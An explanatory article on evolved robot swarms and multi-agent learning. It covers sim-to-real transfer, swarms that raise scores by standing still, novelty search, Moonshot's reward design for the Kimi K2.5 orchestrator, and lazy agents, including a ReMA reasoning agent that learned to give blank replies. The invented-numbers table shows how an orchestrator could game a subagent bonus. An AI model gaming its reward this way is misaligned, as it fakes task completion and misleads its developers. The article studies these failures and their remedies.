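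### How well a second simulator predicts real performance

A pseudo-reality might replace some of those tests. Ligot and Birattari gathered 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, all with known scores on real e-pucks, and compared ways of predicting those scores. They measured the error of a prediction as

$$\text{error} = \left(\frac{\text{predicted score} - \text{real score}}{\text{real score}}\right)^2$$

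For evolved networks, the original simulator had a median error of almost 26, which corresponds to predicting about six times the real score. The hand-picked pseudo-reality had a median error of 1, which corresponds to twice the real score. Both simulators were fairly accurate for controllers made from modules or written by people, with median errors of 0.1 or less.

Designers often need to know only which of two controllers is better. The original simulator ranked the two correctly in 47% of comparisons, slightly worse than chance, and the pseudo-reality did so in 54%. When the controllers came from different families, such as an evolved network and a set of modules, the pseudo-reality was correct in 67% of comparisons and the original simulator in 51%. When they came from the same family, both simulators were correct less than half the time.

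A second simulator can therefore show that a controller is fragile, but it is a poor way to choose between evolved networks. Testing each controller in about 30 randomly sampled simulators was more reliable than testing it in one, though no better overall than using the hand-picked pseudo-reality. Ligot and Birattari suggest using such tests to decide when to stop evolution or to discard fragile controllers, but they still expect tests on real robots to be necessary.

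### Ten small boats on a river inlet

Some evolved swarms do transfer to real robots. For *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2016), Duarte, Costa and colleagues built ten boats, each 60 centimetres long and costing about 300 euros, and tested them on a stretch of water in Lisbon connected to the Tagus. They evolved the controllers with NEAT, one of the methods that later failed on the e-pucks. Their crude, two-dimensional simulator ignored fluid dynamics and assumed that the boats would drift half as fast as they actually did.

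The boats nevertheless reached a series of waypoints about as quickly as simulated ones. They covered an area better than in simulation, partly because some of the real boats were faster. At gathering in one cluster, one controller did better in reality than in simulation, one did worse and one did about the same.

The boats did worst at dispersing, a task in which eight of them had to spread out until each was 20 metres from its nearest neighbour. All three controllers came within about a metre of this distance in simulation, but on the water the best was off by about 2 metres and the other two did considerably worse. The simulated boats held their positions by circling slowly, but the real boats made larger circles and drifted away, much as in Birattari's example.

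Duarte and colleagues credit the noise in their simulator, along with changes in the boats' starting positions and number (five to ten). Some of the noise lasted for a whole trial, such as changes to the maximum motor speed, so a controller had to work with boats that were consistently faster or slower than normal. This may have prepared it better for differences in hardware than momentary noise would have.

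The boats also avoided the conditions that caused the e-pucks most trouble. They worked in open water without walls, and the fitness function cut a controller's score by up to 90% if any two boats came within 3 metres of each other. Even in the clustering task, boats up to 7 metres apart counted as together. The boats rarely had reason to touch, so errors in modelling contact mattered little. They also had GPS and radioed their positions to boats within 40 metres, whereas an e-puck senses much less.

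The two studies used different standards for success. Duarte and colleagues chose the three best controllers from ten evolutionary runs, while Hasselmann and colleagues tested the result of every run. Duarte and colleagues also didn't compare their boats with a random walk, and most of their results came from only a few trials. The boat results show that evolved controllers can transfer to real robots under favourable conditions, but not how often they would. Evolved behaviour also transferred to hardware in the signalling robots that misled each other about food.

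### Transfers since 2025

The reality gap remains an open problem across robotics, according to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025). Nobody appears to have repeated the nine-way comparison with newer methods. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) cites the comparison as confirming the effectiveness of CMA-ES, although Hasselmann and colleagues found no practical advantage over the much simpler EvoStick.

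Two recent studies moved swarms trained by other methods onto real robots. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026) trained three TurtleBots, which are wheeled research robots, to copy demonstrations from people or from controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A neural network learned to tell demonstrated behaviour from imitations, while the robots' controller learned to produce imitations that the network would classify as demonstrations.

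On the real robots, nearly all the behaviours remained recognizable. The largest changes came from a safety program that took over whenever a robot was about to collide with something. It made the robots stop farther apart when gathering and slow down when they were supposed to drive fast. The simulator had no such program and let robots bump into each other. In a mission that required a steady, moderate speed, the interruptions improved the score. This part of the gap should be easy to close by adding the program to the simulator. Three robots are too few to test what happens in a dense crowd.

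*Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about crowds. Each four-legged robot had to reach a goal using a forward-facing depth camera, without communicating with the others. The team trained the robots together in a detailed simulator and used a simpler model of the physics only to calculate how to improve the controller.

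The controller then ran on six real robots without further tuning. In one test, two teams of three met on a narrow bridge and got past each other. In another, four robots took turns going through a gap wide enough for one. Robots that met head-on kept to the right, although the training objective did not specify this. Other researchers have written the same convention into controllers by hand to prevent deadlock.

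For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a controller on robots that were always alone and then tested it in a simulated crowd. It could avoid obstacles, but fewer robots finished and more fell over than with the controller trained among other robots. In a maze with 128 to 512 robots, the group-trained controller got more than 97% of them through at every group size, while the solitary controller fell further behind as the group grew. Moving from solitary training to a crowd therefore creates a performance gap even within a single simulator.

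Neither study tested a random walk or Chocolate on the same missions, and both differ from the 2021 comparison in their robots, tasks and training. They show that learned swarms can transfer, but not whether the evolutionary methods have improved.

A behaviour may also keep working after a transfer even though part of it no longer affects the result. In *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) took two foraging robots that had evolved to signal to each other on a flat grid, moved them to a simulator with realistic physics, and evolved them further there. One robot then succeeded in 49.8% of 500 trials with the signal on and 49.0% with it off. The other succeeded in 71.2% with it on and 73.4% with it off. Chance could explain both differences, so success rates alone would not have shown whether the robots still needed to communicate.

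### Would a tuned team of LLM agents transfer?

LLM agents have no physical bodies, but like robot swarms, they are developed in one setting and used in another. Developers may adjust the prompts until a team does well on a benchmark, or train the agents together. The team could come to depend on the partners, group size or tasks used in development, and then do worse in live use. Whether this happens for the same reason as in evolved swarms has not been tested.

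Results in both the dining philosophers and SwarmBench experiments changed with group size, but nobody had first tuned those agents for one size, so the changes aren't evidence of overfitting. The four-legged robots are a closer parallel because a controller trained alone did badly around other robots, but their problem was seeing and avoiding other bodies.

The effect may be smaller in language models, because selection in one simulator shapes everything an evolved controller does, while changing a language model's prompt leaves its earlier training in place. Training the model further on a narrow set of team tasks might be riskier than changing its prompt.

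A proper test would tune a team of AI agents in one setting, freeze its prompts and weights, and then measure its performance with unfamiliar partners, in a larger group and on live work. If overfitting is the cause, longer tuning should eventually raise the benchmark score while lowering performance elsewhere, as with overdesign. Teams held to a simple fixed protocol should lose less performance in the new settings, as Chocolate did. The test would also need an equivalent of the random walk, such as an untuned team built on the same model. If that team's performance dropped just as much, the drop would more likely be due to a harder setting than to overfitting.

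## Swarms that raise their score without doing the task

An overfitted swarm does its task well in simulation but badly on real robots. Other swarms fail the task even in simulation, while their score goes up. Evolution and reinforcement learning respond only to the score, so they keep any behaviour that raises it, including behaviour the designer would reject. Raising the score without doing the task is called gaming the score or, in reinforcement learning, reward hacking.

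A swarm can earn a respectable score without doing anything useful for two reasons. The score may reward the wrong thing, so that the unwanted behaviour scores highest. Or the score may rank behaviours correctly, but the search has settled on a local optimum, a poor but safe solution that any small change makes worse. A designer can tell which problem it is by scoring the intended behaviour. If it scores higher than the evolved behaviour, the search got stuck. Otherwise, the score rewards the wrong thing, and more searching won't help.

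The best-known collection of such cases is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by Lehman, Clune and colleagues. Most of its stories concern a single simulated creature or program, but one involves a population of self-copying programs. Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutants that copied themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment. The programs evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. Each program did this on its own, so it was not a collective failure. The collection also includes robots that hid information about food from one another, because they were competing and not because their score was faulty.

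### Swarms that make their surroundings predictable

Kaiser and Hamann's swarms, which were scored on how well they predicted their own sensor readings, show how a group can make a score easy to earn. An agent can raise this score by predicting better or by making its surroundings easier to predict. Critics of this kind of score call the second possibility the dark-room problem, because an agent could avoid surprises by sitting in a dark, unchanging room.

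In a swarm, the other members are a large part of each agent's surroundings, so if they all hold still, everyone's readings stay constant. Most of the evolved patterns produced this kind of environment, which Kaiser and Hamann call "boring". The agents formed lines, pairs, clusters or a loose scatter, and kept their places by turning on the spot or by trying to drive into a neighbour that blocked them.

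In a sparse arena, agents can get much of the score by always predicting "empty". With 100 agents on a 29 by 29 grid, the other 99 fill about 12% of the remaining cells, so if they were scattered at random, this prediction would be right about 88% of the time. The best evolved swarms on that grid had a median score of 0.93. On a 15 by 15 grid, always predicting "empty" would score only about 0.56, and the evolved swarms reached 0.71.

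More realistic simulated robots did much the same. Kaiser and Hamann simulated ten Thymio IIs, small two-wheeled robots, with a safety program that stopped them near other robots or at the edge of the arena. Most evolved swarms either stood still or circled on the spot. Some robots drove until the safety program halted them, which guaranteed constant readings. Controllers with random settings behaved in more varied ways, but their median score was no higher than 0.58 in any arena, compared with at least 0.88 in every arena for the evolved controllers.

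The researchers then gave four robots small wooden boxes to push, hoping for more complex behaviour. In simulation, most swarms still drove in small circles. On real robots, three of the four completed runs ended with the robots circling, and the fourth ended with them driving backwards. The circling robots had cleared the boxes from their paths early on, so their pressure sensors then had almost nothing to detect.

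Kaiser and Hamann had not set a task, so none of this was cheating. They wanted to see which behaviours would appear without one, and they found a variety of patterns. But the experiments show a risk for designers who use such a score hoping to get an active swarm. Standing still together is one of the highest-scoring behaviours, so a longer search would not get the robots moving.

### Five robots and one charging station

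Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, describe swarms that got stuck even though the score ranked the intended behaviour highest. Five simulated robots had to share a charging station that held one robot at a time. Each started with 1,000 units of energy and spent 5 units a second standing still or 10 at full speed. A trial lasted 250 seconds, so no robot could survive without recharging. The score was

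$$F = 0.9\cdot\frac{\text{robots alive at the end}}{5} + 0.1\cdot\text{average energy}$$

where average energy is a fraction of full charge, taken over all five robots and the whole trial. The researchers added the second term because only about 1% of random controllers kept even one robot alive. Without it, almost every controller in the first generation would have scored zero, and selection would have had nothing to work with.

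The energy term also made idleness pay. The table gives approximate scores, worked out from the paper's figures.

| What the robots do | Survivors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All drive at full speed and never find the station | 0 | 0.02 |
| All stand still until their energy runs out | 0 | 0.04 |
| One occupies the station until the end | 1 | a little over 0.2 |
| All take turns at the station | 5 | up to about 0.98 |

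A swarm that stands still scores twice as much as one that searches and fails. A controller that moves slightly more uses more energy and rarely finds the station, so evolution tends to discard it, even though a swarm must move to get the much higher scores further down the table.

Ordinary evolution came close to the maximum in 10 of 30 runs. In another 10, it never scored much higher than a random population. Some of those swarms barely moved until they ran out of energy. In others, the robots moved slowly in small circles until one found the station and stayed there, while the other four died.

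The same paper describes a milder local optimum in a gathering task. Seven robots earned a higher score the closer they ended up to their common centre. Robots placed at random already scored about 0.55, and moving could easily spread them out, so the best early controllers made the robots stand still or wander. Evolution got past this stage in 29 of the 30 runs, which shows that a local optimum can delay a search by many generations without stopping it permanently.

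### Rewarding new behaviour instead of progress

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, ignores the task score and selects controllers that behave differently from earlier ones. Standing still is new only once, so the search has no reason to stay there. The designer first chooses a few numbers that describe what a swarm did. The novelty of a swarm *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar swarms seen so far:

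$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here *μ*<sub>i</sub> is the description of the *i*-th most similar swarm. Gomes and colleagues used 15 neighbours. They still calculated the task score, but only to pick the best controller afterwards.

For the charging task, they first described each swarm by the number of surviving robots and their average energy. Novelty search then reliably found controllers that kept four or five robots alive, and it scored significantly higher than ordinary evolution. In the gathering task, it did about as well as ordinary evolution and found solutions that ordinary evolution had missed. In some of these solutions, the robots first drove to the walls, which spread them out and lowered their score, and then gathered.

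Novelty search did worse when the researchers added two more numbers to the description of the charging task: the robots' average speed and their distance from the station. A swarm whose robots died could now count as new because they had moved at a different speed or been at a different distance from the station. In nearly all the kinds of behaviour that the search explored, at most one robot survived. The method had avoided the trap in the score, but it could now explore differences that didn't matter to the task. The description that worked best used the same two quantities as the task score, so the designer still had to know which quantities mattered.

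One compromise is to count novelty only for swarms whose task score passes a threshold, and to raise the threshold as the search goes on. Another is to add the novelty and task scores together. Gomes and colleagues report that such combinations can improve on novelty search alone. But because both methods use the task score, they also bring back the risk that it rewards the wrong thing.

Kaiser and Hamann compared novelty search with their own method and found a different drawback. Across all 250,000 controllers tried on each grid, novelty search produced more kinds of pattern than their method, but fewer of the agents in each swarm joined the main pattern. The good results then had to be selected from the rest. When the researchers kept the 50 controllers whose patterns included the most agents, most of those controllers produced clusters, and the rarer patterns largely disappeared.

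### Filters and human judgement

Unproductive swarms are common even before any selection. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) simulated 24 robots whose controller was four numbers, which set the speeds of the two wheels when the robot sensed another robot and when it didn't. Of 1,000 controllers chosen at random, 777 produced nothing the researchers counted as a collective behaviour. Nobody had selected these controllers for a score, so the swarms weren't gaming one, but they show how much of what a search can reach is inactive or aimless.

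The researchers wrote filters to reject such controllers without simulating them. If the wheel speeds are *a* and *b* with no robot in view and *c* and *d* with one in view, the filters catch three kinds:

- Slow swarms, in which all four speeds are close to zero.
- Passive swarms, which go nowhere. If |*a* + *b*| + |*c* + *d*| is small, the wheels turn in opposite directions and the robots spin on the spot. If *c* and *d* are the reverse of *a* and *b*, the robots go back and forth.
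- Neglectful swarms, in which *c* and *d* almost equal *a* and *b*, so that a robot hardly reacts to the others.

It is unclear how well the filters work. Mattson and Brown report that filtering cut the share of uninteresting swarms from 77.7% to 40.1%. But in their more detailed count, the filters caught only 230 of the 777 uninteresting swarms and wrongly removed 12 interesting ones, which would leave the share at about 72%. The filters also require inferring behaviour from the controller, which is easy when the controller is four numbers but impractical when it is a large neural network.

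Human feedback can replace the hand-written description that novelty search needs. In Mattson and Brown's method, a neural network learned to turn pictures of the robots' paths into five numbers, so that similar behaviours got similar numbers. A person then sorted some of the pictures into groups, and the network was adjusted to match those groups. With a second sensor on each robot, novelty search based on these numbers found an average of 6.1 distinct behaviours, compared with 5.1 for a description written by experts. With one sensor, the averages were closer, at 6.0 and 5.8.

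People contributed less to this than the headline suggests. For robots with two sensors, the network's similarity judgments were correct 72.1% of the time before it had any human labels, and 74.3% with labels and filtering combined. The method also missed a rare behaviour that random sampling had found once in 160 tries. The person indicated only which behaviours looked alike, not which were useful. This feedback can keep a search from returning many versions of the same behaviour, but nobody tested whether it stops a swarm from raising its score without doing the task.

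### Rewriting the score

When the score rewards the wrong thing, the direct remedy is to change it. Kaiser and Hamann did this by fixing some or all of the agents' predictions in advance, so that agents could score well only by making them come true. They wanted the agents to form lines, in which each agent has neighbours in front and behind. On a 20-by-20 grid, 25% of runs produced lines when all the predictions were left to evolve. Fixing the four predictions for the cells directly ahead and behind raised the share to 90%, and fixing all 14 raised it to 100%.

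On the more crowded 15-by-15 grid, fixing only four predictions produced lines in just 36% of runs. The other runs produced clusters of various kinds, which also met the fixed predictions because an agent in a cluster has neighbours in front and behind too. Fixing every prediction ruled out these clusters, but the designer had to know exactly what each agent should sense once the task was done. That is feasible for a line but much harder for a task such as foraging, where the right readings change all the time.

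Gomes and colleagues had the opposite problem with their energy term. They added it to guide a search that would otherwise have had no direction, but in some runs it led the search toward standing still. Designers often add such helper rewards, which is called reward shaping. A helper reward can move a search away from one poor solution but give it a new way to score without doing the task. Both problems occurred when a company trained a language model to manage other agents.

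### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to act as an orchestrator. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The orchestrator had one tool to create a subagent with its own instructions and another to assign it work. It could direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, according to the announcement on Kimi's website.

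Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and froze the subagents, which were copies of earlier versions of the model. The report gives two reasons: training everything together was likely to be unstable, and credit assignment would be difficult because a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did its part well.

*Kimi K2.5* names two ways the orchestrator's training could go wrong. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator does everything itself although it could delegate. The report describes this as a local optimum, where training gets stuck, and the announcement calls it common. In "spurious parallelism", the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task usefully, because it earns a reward for creating them even when they don't help.

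The reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term, *r*<sub>parallel</sub>, rewards creating subagents, to prevent serial collapse. The second, *r*<sub>finish</sub>, rewards subagents for completing their assigned subtasks, to prevent spurious parallelism. The last, *r*<sub>perf</sub>, measures how well the whole task was done. The weights *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> shrink to zero during training, so by the end only *r*<sub>perf</sub> counts.

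Moonshot also changed how it counted the work. An ordinary count adds up every step by every agent, so dividing a job among ten subagents saves nothing. Moonshot counted critical steps, which follow the slowest path through the job:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Bigr)$$

The job has *T* stages. In each stage, *S*<sub>main</sub> is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, usually one, and the second term is the number taken by the slowest subagent. If three subagents running in parallel take 8, 9 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps, although the four agents took 28 steps in total.

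### When idle subagents pay

An example with invented numbers shows why a simple bonus for creating subagents would backfire. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each subagent created adds 0.05, and the finish reward is worth 0.3 if every subagent completes its subtask. An orchestrator that works alone needs 30 steps and succeeds 60% of the time. One that divides the job well among three subagents succeeds 80% of the time. The table gives the average reward for four strategies.

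| Strategy | Critical steps | Result plus creation bonus | With finish reward added | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Divides the job among three subagents | 12 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Works alone, creates ten subagents that finish nothing | 31 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Works alone, gives ten subagents trivial subtasks | 32 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0.60 |

With only the creation bonus, the orchestrator earns more by creating ten idle subagents than by actually dividing up the work. The finish reward corrects this only if the idle subagents leave their subtasks unfinished. The orchestrator earns the most by giving each subagent a trivial subtask, because then they all finish.

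Moonshot's other two measures both close that gap in the example. If the bonuses shrink to zero, only the result counts and the honest division scores highest. A limit of 20 critical steps works even while the bonuses still apply. The three strategies in which the orchestrator does the real work alone would run out of steps and lose their 0.60, so the trivial subtasks would earn 0.80 and the honest division 1.25.

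The example also shows why Moonshot might have wanted a bonus. Early in training, the orchestrator is likely to divide jobs badly. If a badly divided job succeeded only 40% of the time, a reward based only on the result would give 0.40 for delegating and 0.60 for working alone, and the orchestrator might never practise delegating enough to get good at it. With both bonuses, a badly divided job would earn 0.85 if it were split among three subagents that all finished.

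Critical steps measure time rather than total effort, so an extra subagent that finishes before the slowest one adds nothing to the count, even if its work is useless. *Kimi K2.5* says that such subagents bring "little benefit" under this measure, but they also incur little penalty. A limit on critical steps can therefore stop an orchestrator from passing off solitary work as teamwork, but it doesn't stop a team that works well from wasting computing power on a few unnecessary members.

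### What Moonshot disclosed

Moonshot published the form of the reward, the purpose of each of its parts, the formula for critical steps and the types of training tasks. The tasks included broad searches and collections of long documents that a single agent would struggle to get through within its step limit. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to delegate, so it had to learn when delegating helped.

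Moonshot did not publish the two weights, how fast they shrank or the exact formula for *r*<sub>parallel</sub>. The missing formula matters because a reward for each new subagent is easier to game than a reward for time saved. Moonshot's wording suggests that it rewarded each new subagent, but Zhang (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes a reward for time saved. Moonshot also did not report how often either failure occurred or compare its results with training runs that left out one part of the reward. Zhang concludes that outsiders could not reproduce the method from what Moonshot disclosed.

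On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the finished system scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for the same model working alone. Part of that gap came from the single agent running out of room for text, since it scored 74.9% when it could discard its earlier history. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the system scored 79.0% to the single agent's 72.7%, and reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster.

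These results show that the orchestrator had not collapsed into working alone and that delegation helped on these tasks. They don't show which part of the reward was responsible or how many of the subagents were needed. In Moonshot's training curves, accuracy and the number of agents working in parallel rise together. Real teamwork would produce this pattern, but spurious parallelism would also increase the number of agents.

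The two failures Moonshot describes have the same causes as the robot failures. Gomes and colleagues' robots stood still because searching used energy before it brought any benefit, and an orchestrator works alone because delegation goes badly before it goes well. In both cases the designers added a helper reward that could be earned without doing the task. To fix this, Moonshot phased out its helper rewards during training, while Gomes and colleagues kept theirs and changed the search algorithm. Without a test of each part of Moonshot's reward, the comparison depends on the company's own diagnosis.

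Other reward terms for teams of agents have similar weaknesses. Zhang's survey describes agents that write longer messages when a judge scores them, and agents that make needless tool calls when each successful call earns a reward. Zhang suggests that each added term gives the agents another thing to exploit, but presents this as a hypothesis because the published methods are too different to compare directly. None of the methods in the survey adjusts the weights of the reward terms automatically during training, so developers set them by hand.

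In Moonshot's system, only the orchestrator could learn to game the reward, because the subagents were frozen. When every member of a team learns from a shared reward, some may also learn to leave the work to the others.

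## Team members that leave the work to others

When team members learn simultaneously from a shared reward, each receives the same amount regardless of what it contributes. A member can therefore become a "lazy agent", which stops contributing but is still rewarded for its teammates' work. The failure is collective because an agent working alone would receive no reward for doing nothing.

### One reward for the whole team

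When robots are rewarded only for their team's total, credit assignment gets harder as the team grows. Suppose three robots forage, and their hauls vary from hour to hour independently and by about the same amount. Each robot's own haul then accounts for about a third of the variation in its reward. In a team of 100, it accounts for about 1%. The learning algorithm reinforces whatever a robot did in the hours when the reward was high, so in a large team it responds mostly to variation the robot didn't cause.

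*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes a simulation in which each agent chose which night to attend an event, and the team's score depended on how the agents spread out. Agents that learned from the team's score eventually found the best arrangement, but slowly, because their large number "diluted" the signal. Dividing the score among the agents worked much worse, because it could then be in every agent's interest to choose the same night, which shrank the total they shared.

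### How a lazy agent arises

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind named this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). They illustrate it with two football players who learn from the number of goals their team scores. Once one player shoots better, the team does worse on average when the other takes the shot, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

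The same can happen to foraging robots. Say robot A has learned to bring home 10 objects an hour and robot B has learned nothing yet. If B stands still, the team collects 10. If B tries things at random, it brings home nothing and gets in A's way, so the team collects only 8. The algorithm therefore makes standing still more likely. With practice, B might have raised the total to 16, but it gets fewer and fewer chances to practise. B is at a local optimum, like the robots that stood still because looking for a charging station used energy.

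Sunehag and colleagues observed laziness in pairs of simulated agents that they trained in small mazes, where each agent saw only four squares ahead and two to either side. In a task called Fetch, the team earned 3 points when an agent picked up an object and 5 when it delivered one, so the best plan was for one agent to collect while the other returned. When a single learner chose the moves for both agents, it could settle on a policy in which one agent worked and the other did little. The problem for agents that learned separately was that they received rewards for deliveries they couldn't see.

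Evidence from robot swarms is thinner. *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024) warns that under a team reward some robots may be "lazy" while others do the work. It gives each microrobot its own reward as a precaution, but does not record any robot becoming lazy. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that drones with a shared reward succeeded far less often as their grid grew, while success fell less with individual rewards. The paper attributes this to unclear credit, but a low success rate could also mean that every drone learned badly.

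### The difference one robot makes

One remedy is to reward each robot for what the team would lose without it. This difference reward is

$$D_i = G - G_{-i}$$

where *G* is the team's score and *G*<sub>−i</sub> is the score it would have had without member *i*. Suppose that three robots bring home 12 objects in an hour. Robots A and B slow each other down slightly, so each would bring home one more object if the other were absent. Robot C stands out of the way.

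| Robot | Objects brought home | Team's total without it | Shared reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

C gets the same shared reward as A but a difference reward of zero. In the next hour, C brings home one object without delaying anyone, but the objects are farther away and A and B bring home only 8 between them. C's shared reward drops from 12 to 9, which would discourage it from helping, while its difference reward rises from 0 to 1.

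C can't change the score the team would have had without it, so anything that raises C's difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount. C therefore can't gain at the team's expense. In the simulation with the nightly event, agents given this reward learned much faster than agents rewarded with the team's score.

The same property means that the difference reward can't help a robot get past a bad start. If C's first attempts bring home one object but cause the others to bring home three fewer, the total falls from 12 to 10 and C's difference reward is −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets for standing still. The reward removes unearned credit and the noise from teammates, but a robot still scores higher by staying idle than by practicing clumsily. Idleness is sometimes the right choice, as it was for the ants and robots that kept a narrow tunnel clear by resting.

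### Why real robots can't easily measure it

A robot in a swarm usually doesn't know the team's score, let alone what the score would have been without it. To measure that second score directly, someone would have to return every object, robot and battery to its starting state and repeat the hour-long run with that robot removed. Doing this for each member of a 20-robot swarm takes 20 extra runs.

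Even those runs might not give each robot fair credit. If either of two robots could do a job alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. A fuller method considers every possible subset of the team, but Cazenille and colleagues point out that the work then grows exponentially with the number of robots. A team of three has eight subsets, and a team of 20 has more than a million.

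Researchers therefore use substitutes. The microrobot team compared the performance it measured on real robots with a simulation that left one robot out, so the comparison is only as accurate as the simulation. Another shortcut is to delete an agent's contribution from the record without working out how the others would have reacted. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls this purely "fictional" because it ignores how the system would have developed.

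*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) explains that foraging robots can use time in place of the score. Kaminka and Douchan's corrected learning signal is a difference reward that uses time in this way.

The usual practice of giving every robot the same controller and scoring the whole group avoids the question. But Cazenille and colleagues note that a central computer must then do the learning, so the practice doesn't suit robots that must keep learning from one another after deployment.

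### Learning to divide the reward

Value decomposition needs neither extra runs nor a separate reward for each agent. In the method of Sunehag and colleagues, each agent has a neural network that predicts how much future reward will follow from an action *a*<sup>i</sup>, given what that agent has seen and done so far, *h*<sup>i</sup>. The prediction for a team of *d* agents is the sum of the individual ones:

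$$Q_{\text{team}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} Q_i(h^i, a^i)$$

During training, the algorithm compares the sum of the agents' predictions with the team's reward and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error. An agent that is about to deliver an object can see that a reward is coming, while its teammate across the maze can't, so the deliverer's network learns to predict most of that reward. In Fetch, an agent's own predicted value did rise sharply just before it made a delivery. After training, each agent acts alone and picks the action that its own network values most highly.

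Across seven versions of the maze tasks, with ten runs each, agents with value decomposition clearly outperformed both separate learners and a single learner that did not use it. But the method did not always prevent laziness. On a Fetch map with one narrow corridor, where agents easily block each other, one agent still became lazy when the two had separate networks. This stopped when they shared one network, because anything one agent learned was also available to the other.

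The sum is also an approximation. Suppose two robots earn 1 if they push a box together, and anything else earns 0. A sum that correctly predicts 0 when neither robot pushes, and when only one does, must also predict 0 when both push. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, make a similar objection for language models, where the value of a message depends heavily on what the other agents do with it.

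### A reasoning agent that stopped reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case of laziness among LLM agents. It examines ReMA, an existing system in which two agents solve mathematics problems by taking turns. A planning agent decides what to do next, and a reasoning agent carries it out. Both run on the same model weights with different prompts, and training gives every turn the same credit, based on the final answer.

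As training went on, the reasoning agent increasingly left its replies blank or just summarized or copied the planner's text. In one example, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L occurs twice but missed the second E, and calculated 2,520. The reasoning agent replied with a blank, the planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the answer instead of the correct 1,260. In a version of the system trained to prevent this, the reasoning agent counted the letters itself and found both repeats.

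Zhang and colleagues had not expected agents that take turns to leave the work to others. A useless reply becomes part of what the next agent reads, so it should hurt the team, and training should discourage it.

To measure laziness, they tested how much each reply affected the next one. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of a text. The researchers blocked all attention to one reply and compared the model's predictions for the next step with and without the block. If *p* is the model's normal distribution over possible next words and *q* is the distribution with the reply hidden, a standard measure of the gap is

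$$\text{influence} = \sum_{w} p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

A blank reply gets an influence score close to zero because hiding it changes almost nothing. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. This left the planner working almost alone, as Moonshot's orchestrator also risked doing.

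The measure is good at detecting laziness, because a reply that has no influence on what comes next can't have helped. But an influential reply isn't necessarily useful, since a misleading one can also change what comes next.

### Two turns against four

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a detail in the training formula. The algorithm has the agents try each question several times and computes an advantage *A*, which is positive for attempts that score above the group's average and negative for those below it. It then divides by the number of turns *T*, so that long exchanges don't dominate training:

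$$\text{push on each turn} \propto \frac{A}{T}$$

Suppose two attempts begin the same way and both reach the right answer, with *A* = 1, but one takes two turns and the other four.

- In the two-turn exchange, each turn gets a push of 1/2.
- In the four-turn exchange, each turn gets a push of 1/4.

Where the attempts diverge, training reinforces the reply that led to the short exchange twice as strongly as the other, although both attempts were equally successful. Blank and copied replies tend to occur in short exchanges. The researchers confirmed this for the first 20 training steps, when exchanges with such replies had fewer turns on average.

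The explanation is weaker than the paper suggests. When both answers are wrong, the formula penalizes short exchanges more than long ones, although the paper states the opposite. With *A* = −1, each turn of the short exchange gets −1/2, while each turn of the long one gets −1/4. The bias toward short exchanges therefore comes only from attempts that scored above average. The shared credit also matters, because it lets a blank reply receive as much credit as the planner's work.

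### What the fix achieved

The researchers first tried a prompt that told the reasoning agent never to give blank or trivial replies. They then built a fuller fix with three parts:

1. Training no longer divides by the number of turns.
2. Each reply earns extra credit for its influence on the next step, averaged over similar replies in other attempts so that one lucky wording doesn't count for much.
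3. The reasoning agent can discard its earlier replies and start again. It earns credit if this makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely.

They compared four versions of a model with 7 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Version | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% | 375 |
| After joint training | 74.4% | 372 |
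| Joint training and a prompt against laziness | 75.6% | 378 |
| Full fix | 78.4% | 392 |

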